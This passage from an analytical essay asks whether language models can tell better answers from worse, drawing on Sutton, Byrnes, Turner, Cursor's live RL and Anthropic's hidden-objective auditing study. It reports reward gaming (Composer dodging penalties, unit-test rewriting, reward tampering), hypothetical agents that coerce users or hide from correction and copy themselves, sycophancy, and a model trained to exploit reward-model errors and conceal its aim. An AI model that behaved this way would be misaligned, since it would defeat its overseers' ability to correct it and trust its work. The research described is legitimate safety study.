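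Ratings do face some selection. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, far faster than evolution could have removed a harmful taste. Developers can also compare rated answers with examination results, working code or users' later reports, but they have to choose to do this. An animal that fails to eat will starve whether or not anyone checks, while a reward model that overrates confident medical advice can stay in use until someone investigates what happened to the patients.

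The contrast with animals shows that the standard in a rating can drift away from what matters without anything happening to the model as a result, but it does not show that ratings supply no standard.

### Byrnes's criticism of grounded reward

If ratings need to be connected to consequences, the obvious remedy is to use consequences as the reward. Silver and Sutton recognise that a general assistant cannot pursue one fixed measurement for everybody, so they suggest a neural network that computes a reward suited to the user's goal from the assistant's interactions with the user and the world. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would also report how satisfied she was, and the network would use her reports to adjust how it combines the measurements.

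In this arrangement, the assistant learns from measurements, and people's feedback determines which measurements count. Silver and Sutton note that one could treat the feedback as the assistant's overall objective. Their proposal therefore still relies on human ratings, but users give them after experiencing the results.

Steven Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), argues that Silver and Sutton's plan would be dangerous in a sufficiently capable system. Byrnes works full-time on how to give reinforcement-learning agents the motives their designers intend. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will learn mainly from experience, but he disagrees with them about the rewards.

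Byrnes asks how a system could score well on each example reward without doing what anyone wanted. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the system could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it measures sleep, the system could drug the user. A system that teaches Spanish could bribe or threaten the examiner. User feedback does not solve the problem, because a system could force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes mentions a milder failure in software, where a program rewarded for passing unit tests can replace them with tests that always pass.

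Grounding a reward in the environment doesn't ensure that it rewards the right events. The tracker does record the steps, and the examiner does award the marks. Both happen in the environment after the action, so they fit Silver and Sutton's description, but they are the wrong events to reward.

Silver and Sutton answer part of this in advance by saying that people could notice a badly chosen reward and correct it before it did great harm, as people do now when others exploit the targets they set. They admit that this guarantees nothing. Byrnes accepts that trial and correction works well today and will for some time, but he thinks it will fail once a system can plan around attempts to correct it. A system that expects its developers to change its reward could hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere.

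Byrnes also doubts that combining measurements would help. He argues that if every possible reward in a space of a hundred measurements leads to bad behaviour, any method for choosing among them will choose a bad one. This argument is weaker than his individual examples. The paint shaker raises the step count but does not lower the user's resting heart rate, so a reward that requires both a higher step count and a lower heart rate is harder to cheat than one that requires either alone. Byrnes could answer that a capable enough system would tamper with both devices. His case would then depend on how capable the system becomes, and he supports it with reasoning about algorithms, not with experiments on such systems.

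Byrnes identifies a second problem, which would remain even with a perfect reward. A capable agent chooses plans based on what it has learned to value, which can differ from the reward. For example, many people avoid addictive drugs because they do not want to become addicted, even though taking the drugs would produce a strong reward signal. Their choice is sensible from their point of view, but a designer who expected them to pursue the reward would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

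Byrnes thinks that when a chatbot trained with RLHF acts kindly, people can mostly take this at face value, because it has inherited its tendencies from human text. A system that learned only from its own rewards would not inherit them. Byrnes considers imitation the main reason that today's models behave decently, though Sutton regards it as no substitute for a goal. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that reward gaming will again be a major problem with the next kind of AI, because programmers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language.

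Ratings have the advantage that a rater can penalise a cruel or evasive answer without anyone having to define cruelty as a formula, and can object to a trick that nobody anticipated. If someone attached a step counter to a paint shaker, it would record steps, but a person watching would see that nobody was walking. Outcome measurements are still useful because they can show that advice failed even though every rater liked it. When a measurement is good, a person who can see how the system obtained it can recognise cheating.

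## Whether feedback continues after training

According to premise 4 of Sutton's argument, a language model gets no feedback on its answers after training. If a chatbot advises someone to scrub a wine stain with hot water, the user will soon see that the advice was bad, but that result won't reach the model. Sutton told Patel that a language model learns from training data, "something that will never be available during its normal life".

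The premise that feedback ends with training combines two claims. The first is that no information about success arrives while people are using the model, which is hard to maintain when users can click a thumbs-down button. The second is that the model doesn't change when such information arrives, which depends on what the developer does with the clicks.

### What a thumbs-down changes

In an ordinary chatbot, a thumbs-down does not change the model's weights, and it normally isn't added to the text the model reads. If the user opens a new conversation and asks again, the model is as likely to recommend hot water as it was before.

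Rating a response creates a record. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID, and may also train on it. Neither company promises that a particular rating will affect a later model. If it does, the wait may be long, since most providers release new models only every few months, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

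An animal changes much sooner. Suppose a squirrel expects a reward of 0.6 from a bird feeder, and after each visit moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards what it found. If the feeder stays empty, the estimate falls to 0.54 after one visit and to about 0.21 after ten. A chatbot that recommends hot water with probability 0.6 will keep doing so at the same rate, however many thumbs-down clicks it receives, until its developers release new weights.

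Sutton is right that feedback doesn't change an ordinary chatbot's weights between releases. His critics can reply that a model adapts within a conversation, that later models learn from users' stored clicks, or that some products already train on live reactions.

### Correction within a conversation

The user could also type that the hot water has set the stain. Her message becomes part of the context, the text the model takes as input, and the next answer will probably be different. Researchers call this in-context learning because the change comes from the context while the weights stay fixed.

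Several teams have tested whether a model can learn from rewards given in its context. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, reported that models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters could learn classification tasks this way. However, the process was unstable, and the models were fundamentally limited in reasoning about their errors.

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. After each attempt, a second copy of GPT-4.1 scored every step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24. The next prompt contained all the earlier attempts with their scores, and an instruction either to try something new or to build on the best attempts.

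By the end, the model had solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% when it made each attempt without seeing the earlier ones. Seeing earlier attempts could help even without scores, because the model can avoid repeating itself, so the researchers also tried removing the rewards. Performance fell, as it did when they kept only the last three attempts in the context.

The scores in the Game of 24 came from the same model that was playing, so they gave it no new information. Another experiment in the same paper addresses this problem better. A model tried to write the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training data ended, and received a score for how much of the real abstract it had recovered. Its abstracts kept improving over 200 attempts, whereas independent sampling soon stopped producing better ones. The model could not have remembered the real abstracts,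 so the scores must have guided it.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, dispute that models generally learn from rewards given in the prompt. They showed a model earlier attempts at programming problems and at ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. They attached the true rewards, reversed them so that the worst attempt had the best score, replaced them with random numbers, or left them out. In all four conditions, the model did better than when it saw no earlier attempts, and by similar amounts. Reversed rewards did slightly worse than true ones on the programming problems.

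The researchers then held the earlier attempts fixed and tested six models on 60 programming problems each. True rewards led to better results than random rewards, reversed rewards and no earlier attempts in only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. This count may be a little low because ties were not counted as improvements due to the reward. If a model solved a problem perfectly under every condition, the researchers classed its improvement as independent of the reward.

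Their other measurements are more informative. They showed one model ten earlier programs for a problem and counted how often it wrote the worst or the best of them again:

| What the model saw | Repeated the worst program | Repeated the best program |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten programs without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten programs with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with that program's score reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |
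| True scores, with that program placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

The scores moved the model in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict. But the model was still more likely to write a bad program after being shown it with its bad score than after being shown nothing. Moving the best program to the end of the list had a far larger effect than any score did. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model mostly imitates the programs it is shown.

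The two sets of results may both be right. Song's team filled the context with as many attempts as would fit, while Kwon's used at most ten at a time. Kwon's team tested small and mid-sized models, and says its findings may not hold above 100 billion parameters. Neither team tested the strongest models of 2026. A score of 0 also gives a model less information than a written comment explaining what went wrong, such as that hot water set the stain.

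Even a large improvement within a conversation disappears when the conversation ends, unless the product saves a note of it. Sutton says such improvement is not learning. His former student Khurram Javed put the point more carefully when they appeared together on Sequoia Capital's podcast. He said that new text changes the model's state, and that the model has already learned how to continue from that kind of state. On this view, a model that switches to cold water after a complaint is using what it learned in training about what people tend to write after a complaint.

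That seems a fair description, but a temporary change could still be enough for a sense of better or worse. A person with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes, but while it lasts she can realise that she gave a bad answer and prefer a better one. She just can't build on that realisation later. If in-context correction falls short, it is more likely because, as Kwon's results suggest, the model may be copying a pattern without ranking anything.

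### Learning across versions

Suppose the developers use the thumbs-down, along with many others, to train the next version, which then recommends blotting 83% of the time. The series of versions has improved, although the version that gave the bad advice never did. One could say that the learner is the series, and that it constantly receives feedback from normal use.

Whether this helps a particular model depends partly on how the developers make its successor. If they continue training from the old weights, the new version is arguably the same model after a delay. If they start again with a new base model, the successor inherits little besides the data. Sutton expects that people will one day copy intelligent robots and let each copy "keep learning from there". This suggests he would count a copy as carrying on what the original had learned, so he can't consistently insist on strict identity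 here.

He and Javed have a better objection, about who is doing the learning. Javed asked who would generate a company's synthetic training data if all its engineers went on vacation. The same question applies to clicks. Engineers decide which ratings to keep, how to weight them and whether to release the result, and stored thumbs-down records would improve nothing by themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI's staff worked out that the new GPT-4o was flattering people and put the old version back. If anything learned from that episode, it was the company, with the model as one of its parts.

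Unlike a squirrel, a language model needs staff to keep feedback going after training. This difference depends on how much of the feedback loop people have automated, and some companies have automated much of it.

### Training on live reactions

In the Meta study of "Love" reactions, described earlier, Han and colleagues trained models on reactions that users had already left, in runs lasting a day or two, and then tested the finished models on live users. The models did not change during the test, so the study was closer to the usual arrangement, although it is sometimes taken as a case of learning in use.

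The version that received 28% more hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness. Its biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The model also began saying goodbye too often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. This happened because messages containing "bye" in the data were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, since people tend to leave one as they finish. A heart at the end of a conversation may well express thanks for everything before it, but the training rewarded the goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

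The coding tool Cursor comes nearer to continuous learning. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which she can accept with a keystroke, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain explains the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

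0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of −0.05, so the model earns more by showing nothing. The option of showing nothing gives this reward a reference point, which a comparison between two answers lacks, so a suggestion can be bad and not just worse than another.

The procedure is the policy gradient from the section on training, which averages over the current model's answers. Once an update has changed the model, the old reactions are to answers from a previous version. Cursor therefore has to release the new weights to users and collect fresh reactions before taking another step, and in September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

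The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If users had previously accepted 30 suggestions in 100, they would now accept about 30 in 79, so the benefit to programmers was seeing fewer bad suggestions.

By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates all the model's weights, checks the result on its own tests and releases it. Cursor reports modest gains from its own A/B tests. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's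 code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands by writing instructions in a fixed format, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid instruction. Training therefore penalised failed attempts but not invalid instructions, so Composer began writing invalid instructions on tasks where it would probably have failed. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid instructions as failures.

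A subtler problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward limited it, and Composer edited less and less often until staff noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live training, because real users who want their work done are less likely to accept them than a simulated test is. They acknowledge that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. Meta's problem came from real users, who sent hearts to messages that said goodbye. In Cursor's second case, it was the company's monitoring that caught the fault.

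These systems receive feedback in normal use and change because of it, so premise 4 describes how most companies choose to run language models rather than something true of language models as such. Technical difficulties give the companies reasons for this choice.

### Sutton's position in 2026

Sutton and Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn throughout their lives. On Sequoia Capital's podcast Sutton rejected the term "continual learning" as redundant, because "All learning is continual". When the host, Sonya Huang, suggested that assistants already learn through memories and context, he answered that their weights never change. He still called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

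When Huang then raised Cursor, Javed conceded that Tab and Composer were examples of continual learning, but he thought the method very inefficient. It pools the reactions of thousands or millions of people into each update. Someone who wants to teach her own copy something specific has to compete with everyone else's wishes.

The pooling happens because updating a whole network on one example at a time damages what the network already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers it "totally curable". He would have the system learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with. Continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues published in Nature, does this. Javed doubts that anyone could simply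 apply these methods to an existing language model, and thinks it would have to learn from scratch with them. This is still a research plan, which Sutton and Javed hope to have working in the next couple of years.

They want it mainly because of what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains other minds. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. As an example of what brains can do, Javed cites people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. A system with fixed weights would depend on an engineer to notice the problem.

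### Whether better and worse depend on continual learning

This is a strong case that intelligence, or at least the kind Sutton wants to build, needs continual learning. But the big world hypothesis doesn't support the separate claim that nothing can be better or worse for a system that has stopped learning.

In the original interview, Sutton moved between having a standard and continuing to learn when he argued that learning during normal life requires some way to tell what was right. That makes a standard necessary for learning, but his conclusion about frozen models would require learning to be necessary for a standard. A standard can remain after learning stops, just as the questions in a school's old exams can still have correct answers after the school stops giving lessons.

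Sutton's favourite example, chess, counts against the stronger claim that a goal requires continuing adjustment. If a programmer trains a chess program and then switches off the learning, the program still captures the bishop because it still gives the resulting position a higher value. On the stronger claim, the program would have lost the goal of winning when the learning stopped, even though it plays exactly the same moves. I doubt Sutton would accept this, and nothing he says about chess suggests it.

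Cursor's Tab raises the same difficulty on a shorter timescale. Its weights stay fixed for an hour or two between updates. If a programmer rejects a suggestion during that time, the suggestion was poor by the standard of the reward, and it remains poor even if the company cancels the next update.

A defender of Sutton could reply that a standard belongs to a system only if it goes on acting on that system. A squirrel that finds an empty feeder is changed by the disappointment, whereas a thumbs-down on a frozen chatbot is stored in a database and leaves the chatbot as it was. On this view, the chatbot's answers are better or worse only by somebody else's standard. This is the most promising way to rescue premise 4, but the chess program is a problem for it too, because a frozen program still contains its ranking of positions and uses it to choose moves. The question would then be whether a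 language model contains anything similar, and one can ask that even if the model's weights never change again.

Continual learning would still affect how good the ranking is. If manufacturers introduced a carpet fibre that cold water ruins, a frozen model might keep ranking cold water first for years, while one that learned from its users could change its ranking within a week.

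## Whether the trained model itself tells better from worse

A chess program includes its own method for ranking positions, but developers normally release a chatbot without the reward model that ranked its answers during training. Although the chatbot was trained to a standard, it tells better from worse only if it ranks its own options and that ranking guides what it does.

Two models could both recommend blotting a wine stain 83% of the time for different reasons. One might compare how well each method removes wine and choose the better one, while the other might only have a strong habit of writing "blot" after a question about wine and carpets. Both would earn the same average reward, so the developers could not tell from the training record which model they had made.

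### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning, thinks that people in his own field misunderstand what reward does. His argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) runs roughly like this:

1. Reward enters training as a number that scales an update to the network.
2. The network need never observe that number.
3. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and these usually concern the task.
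4. Reward therefore gives a network dispositions, and does not automatically give it the aim of getting reward.
5. So reward does not "express relative goodness".

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press updates the robot's network, which has just been processing the trash, the can and the position of its arm, so the update strengthens how it recognises trash and picks it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. Turner sees no reason why it should then try to press the button itself, since training has never strengthened a choice made in order to get the button pressed. A robot that cared about clearing away trash would even have a reason not to press the button, because doing so could make it care about buttons.

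Turner argues that training favours seeking reward no more strongly than seeking anything else that reliably accompanies reward. He is responding to the objection that training favours whatever earns the most reward, and so should favour networks that seek reward. If a program earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects all score equally well. He doesn't rule out a "reward optimizer", which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. He thinks some people care about reward for its own sake, but he doesn't expect reward to become a trained system's main motive by default.

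The first four steps fit RLHF well, but they don't fully support the last one. A school mark can change how a pupil studies and also indicate how good her essay was. A reward model's scores likewise indicate how reliably raters prefer one answer to another. Turner's reasoning does show that developers can learn this from the scores without the model learning it. Even if the standard were exact, the model could acquire only habits from training.

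On Turner's account, training increases the reward, but whether the trained agent is trying to increase it is a separate question. This removes the quickest argument against Sutton, that RLHF uses a reward and so must give the model a goal. It also conflicts with Sutton's textbook with Barto, which describes a reinforcement learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes that passage with approval.

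### The reward hypothesis

The textbook's description rests on Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that if one also accepts McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

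They set out to find exactly when the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They then ask when a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, called a Markov reward, can reproduce those preferences. It can do so if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

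| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other | Finding justice and mercy impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one never reverses their order | Wanting the most helpful answers within a limit on average risk |
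| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance of a disaster, however small, for any gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that event | Wanting the second answer to differ from the first |

When the axioms hold, the value of a history obeys

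value(event, then history) = reward(event) + γ(event) × value(history),

where γ is between 0 and 1. If two histories are worth 6 and 4, and an event with a reward of 1 and a γ of 0.9 precedes both, they become worth 6.4 and 4.6, and the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.8.

Developers of chatbots may well have preferences that violate independence. Suppose a company wants the most helpful answers possible, as long as average safety doesn't fall below 0. A cautious answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bold one scores 3 and −1, and a referral to an expert scores 0 and 2. The company prefers the cautious answer to the bold one, which breaks the limit. But if half of all conversations end in a referral, giving the bold answer in the other half yields an average helpfulness of 1.5 and an average safety of 0.5, while giving the cautious one yields 0.5 and 1. Both mixtures respect the limit,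 so the company now prefers the bold answer. No single reward can reproduce this reversal. A developer who adds weighted scores for helpfulness and safety, as Meta did in its study of hearts, replaces the limit with a fixed trade-off between the two.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, and gave efficient procedures for identifying them. One such task lets an agent take either of two actions in one situation, provided it takes the other in a second situation. A Markov reward scores each action separately, so it can't express this condition. A reward that also depends on the agent's earlier actions can, so this limit is less serious than it looks.

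Abel and colleagues also object to completeness. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and nor may a walk on the beach and breakfast. Equal scores would not represent this, because they mean indifference. Suppose the candid and comforting answers in the candle shop case both score 2.0. Any small improvement to the candid answer then makes it the better one, but someone who found candour and comfort incomparable could welcome the improvement and still have no preference between the answers. Abel and colleagues want researchers to recognise such limits, but do not ask them to give up on reward.

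The theorem applies whether the preferences belong to the agent, which can compute the reward from what it observes, or to a designer, who supplies the reward from outside. RLHF is the second case, so the theorem shows only that a reward could encode the preferences of the designer or the raters, if those preferences obey the axioms. Whether the model acquires the same preferences depends on how training changes it. The reward hypothesis and Turner's argument are therefore compatible, and Sutton could accept both if he stopped inferring an agent's goal from the reward used to train it.

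### When reinforcement and imitation make the same change

Sutton contrasts imitating people with learning from reward, but in one simple case the two kinds of training make the same change to the model. This seems to limit the contrast as another way to locate a sense of better or worse.

Suppose an approved answer earns 1, any other answer earns 0, and the developers subtract no baseline. The policy-gradient update multiplies each sampled answer's contribution by its reward, so the unapproved answers drop out. If the carpet model gives ten answers, four of which recommend blotting, and a rater approves those four, the update is

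(1/10) × [4 × ∇log π(blot) + 6 × 0] = 0.4 × ∇log π(blot).

Now suppose the developers discard the six rejected answers and use supervised training to make the other four more likely. The update, averaged over those four, is ∇log π(blot). It has the same direction as the reward-based update and is 2.5 times as large, only because it is divided by four instead of ten. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) accordingly describes training on a model's positively rewarded answers as reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reaches a similar result for rewards of 1 and −1, but only as an approximation that assumes mistakes affect a few steps of a solution.

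The match is exact for one update, because after that the stored answers come from an older version of the model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) analyses the link between the two kinds of training when the answers come from a fixed source. Since x is never less than 1 + log x, it follows that

expected reward ≥ average over the old model's answers of r × (1 + log(π/π_old)).

Supervised training on the approved answers raises a lower bound on the expected reward rather than the expected reward itself. The two are equal at the start, but the bound can fall below the expected reward as the model moves away from its old version.

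Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared such methods on mathematics problems with checkable answers. In their simplest method, RAFT, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and the developers discard the wrong ones and fine-tune the model on the rest. RAFT++ also corrects for the age of the stored answers and limits the correction. GRPO is the method that uses a group's average score as the baseline. The average accuracies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of problems were:

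| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of these methods | 23.6% |
| RAFT | 52.3% |
| PPO | 52.5% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% |
| GRPO | 56.3% |

RAFT improved faster than GRPO early on, but its answers soon became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

Patel argued that next-token prediction is reinforcement learning with very short episodes. Conversely, some reinforcement learning is supervised training on selected answers. But the selection still matters, because a model that copies its own approved answers can develop methods that nobody showed it. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, as *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) defines it, the model copies experts' answers instead.

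Sutton could therefore say that the cycle of trying something and having it judged is what matters, which would preserve his contrast between ways of learning. But, as with RLHF and DPO, if two procedures produce the same network, either both gave it a sense of better or worse or neither did.

### What negative reward adds

A reward of 0 without a baseline leaves a rejected answer alone, while a negative reward pushes it down. Suppose the model has three suggestions for the carpet: scrubbing, blotting and covering the stain with salt. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out how a single reward changes the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Treating each suggestion as one token, and leaving out the size of the step, their formulas give:

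| Suggestion | Probability | Change after a penalty for scrubbing | Change after a reward for blotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub | 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| Blot | 0.3 | +0.18 | +0.21 |
| Salt | 0.1 | +0.06 | −0.03 |

The penalty for scrubbing doesn't indicate what the model should suggest instead. Blotting gains three times as much as salt only because the model already gave it three times the probability. The reward for blotting lowers the raw score of every other suggestion, including salt, which might also have worked.

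Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the smaller Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems, using only the models' correct answers in some runs and only their wrong answers in others. Penalising wrong answers was enough to improve both models. Qwen3-4B then solved 94.0% of test problems from the same benchmark in one attempt and 98.0% within 64 attempts, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% after full GRPO training. Rewarding only correct answers did not improve Qwen3-4B. It improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on the first attempt, but with more than eight attempts the model did worse than before training, because its answers had become too similar.

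Penalties work less well when a model has few good alternatives. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that positive and negative signals worked about equally well on tasks where a model was already strong, but positive signals worked consistently better on logic puzzles where it was weak. Xiong and colleagues found that training on problems where every sampled answer was wrong could significantly harm performance.

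Negative reward lets training use failures, which ordinary imitation can't do. It also makes the result depend heavily on the probabilities the model already assigned to its outputs. Neither kind of update requires the model to compare its options, so only studying the trained model can show whether it does.

### Systems that do evaluate

Turner later added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO that act without a model of the consequences. Other algorithms clearly evaluate. AlphaZero, the game-playing program, estimates its chance of winning after various sequences of moves and uses the estimates to choose a move. A chatbot would do something similar if it wrote 16 answers, scored them with a reward model and showed the user the highest-scoring one. The language model and the reward model together would then be doing the evaluating. PPO's value function does not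 make a chatbot evaluate in this way, because the chatbot does not need that function to write an answer.

Critics reply more directly that a policy-gradient method can train a network that itself learns from reward. In a simple example, one lever pays out 80% of the time and another 20%. A network that receives no input learns to pull the better lever, but if someone then freezes its weights and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling the same one. A network that receives its recent pulls and payouts as input, and trains through many such swaps, can learn to change levers after a run of failures, and it still does so once its weights are frozen.

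An ideal learner that puts the chance of a swap at 5% would raise this to 17% after one failure, 46% after two and 77% after three, when it would change levers. A network that behaves like this is using reward as information about which option is better. Turner's claim that the network need never observe its reward doesn't hold here, because the network's input includes the payouts. It is less certain whether chatbots learn from rewards in this way, because Song's and Kwon's teams got conflicting results.

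### A model trained to please reward models

A language model may be able to aim at its reward without ever observing it, because it can learn from ordinary text how developers grade such models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model to do this.

Researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 errors in reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, using both example answers and reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model. They left the other five out of this second stage, including a supposed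 preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself.

After the second stage of training, the model exploited the remaining five errors substantially more often, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. If it had acquired only 47 habits, it should have ignored them. Reading the documents was not enough to cause this behaviour. But when the researchers left out the documents and kept the rest of the training, the model showed much less of it, so it was apparently using what it had read about reward models.

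Another test used news articles to introduce new reward-model errors. The model read several articles, one of which reported that reward models favour blocks of computer code, and then answered a question about a different article, such as one on solar panels. The researchers checked whether it put its answer in a code block. To rule out the possibility that the model would adopt any group's reported preferences, they also tried articles that attributed similar preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians. Before the second stage of training, the model followed preferences attributed to reward models no more than those attributed to other groups. Afterwards, it followed those attributed to reward models more.

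This is better evidence of evaluation than any number of high scores. The model seems to favour an answer because it believes graders would rate it highly, and it favours a different answer when that belief changes. But this doesn't show that the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The researchers did not offer it a choice between a high score and the behaviour that usually earns one, so they can't tell whether it cares about scores or has learned to act in ways that reward models score highly.

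The experiment is also artificial, because the researchers supplied both the beliefs and the training to act on them. It shows that a language model can learn to aim for what its graders reward, but not how often ordinary RLHF has this result.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers instead of reinforcement learning. This model also exploited errors that had been left out of its training. A version trained only on the high-scoring answers generalised less well, which suggests that training on worse answers alongside better ones helped. But the DPO update did not use a reward, so a model can learn to give answers that reward models score highly without the kind of training that Sutton associates with goals.

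Marks and colleagues also trained their model to hide its aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the training data and the model's weights succeeded, after 1.5, 10 and 31 total hours of work. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed after more than 70 hours. This team noticed many odd behaviours but could not rule out that developers had trained the model to perform each one. Someone talking to an ordinary chatbot has the same difficulty telling an aim from a collection of habits.

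### Reward hacking

Models often earn reward in ways their developers did not intend, and many people think this reward hacking shows that Turner was wrong. In 2026, several reports described agents that tried to work out how a test would score them.

Turner has replied that "reward hacking" covers two different things. One is exploiting a badly specified task, as when a model writes the expected outputs into a program so that it passes its unit tests without solving the problem. The other is pursuing the reward itself, as when a model changes the code that calculates its reward to always return the highest possible number. His essay was about pursuing reward, and he says that nearly all observed cases are of exploiting badly specified tasks. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually trained a model towards tampering with its own reward, which it did in well under 1% of trials.

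He also doubts that a model's written reasoning can settle whether it values reward. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may value reward, but it may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating an idea about AI from its training text, or treating reward as a means to something else.

Turner has since become less confident in his 2022 assumption that a system would acquire other aims before it learned what reward was. Language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He still predicts that standard training will not by itself produce a model that reliably chooses reward over the task and tries to influence the reward signal.

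Turner's distinction is sound, but it matters less for Sutton's claim than for Turner's own. A model can rank its options without caring about reward. In Turner's examples, the robot comes to value putting trash away and people come to value their dogs, so both find some outcomes better than others. A model that searches for any program that will pass the tests may likewise be ranking programs by whether they pass. If so, it has a sense of better or worse in Sutton's terms, though not the one its developers wanted.

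### Models as judges of their own answers

The most direct way to test whether a model can rank its answers is to ask it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models how likely their answers were to be true. The larger models' estimates were reasonably close to how often they were right. Developers now rely on this ability when they use language models as graders.

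A model that can judge an answer on request may not use that judgement when it writes one. In Song's experiment with the Game of 24, GPT-4.1's scores for its own attempts helped guide the next ones, but the researchers had to ask for the scores and put them into the prompt. The model that Marks and colleagues trained gave itself an average of 8.5 when asked to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, yet it remained sycophantic.

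Researchers can also look for evaluation inside the network. They usually use a probe, a simple program that predicts something, such as whether an answer will be correct, from the activity of a network's units. Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that a small share of a language model's units carry most of this information. They call some of these units "value neurons", because their activity predicts how likely the model is to succeed from its current position. Others, which they call "dopamine neurons", track how that expectation changes from one step to the next.

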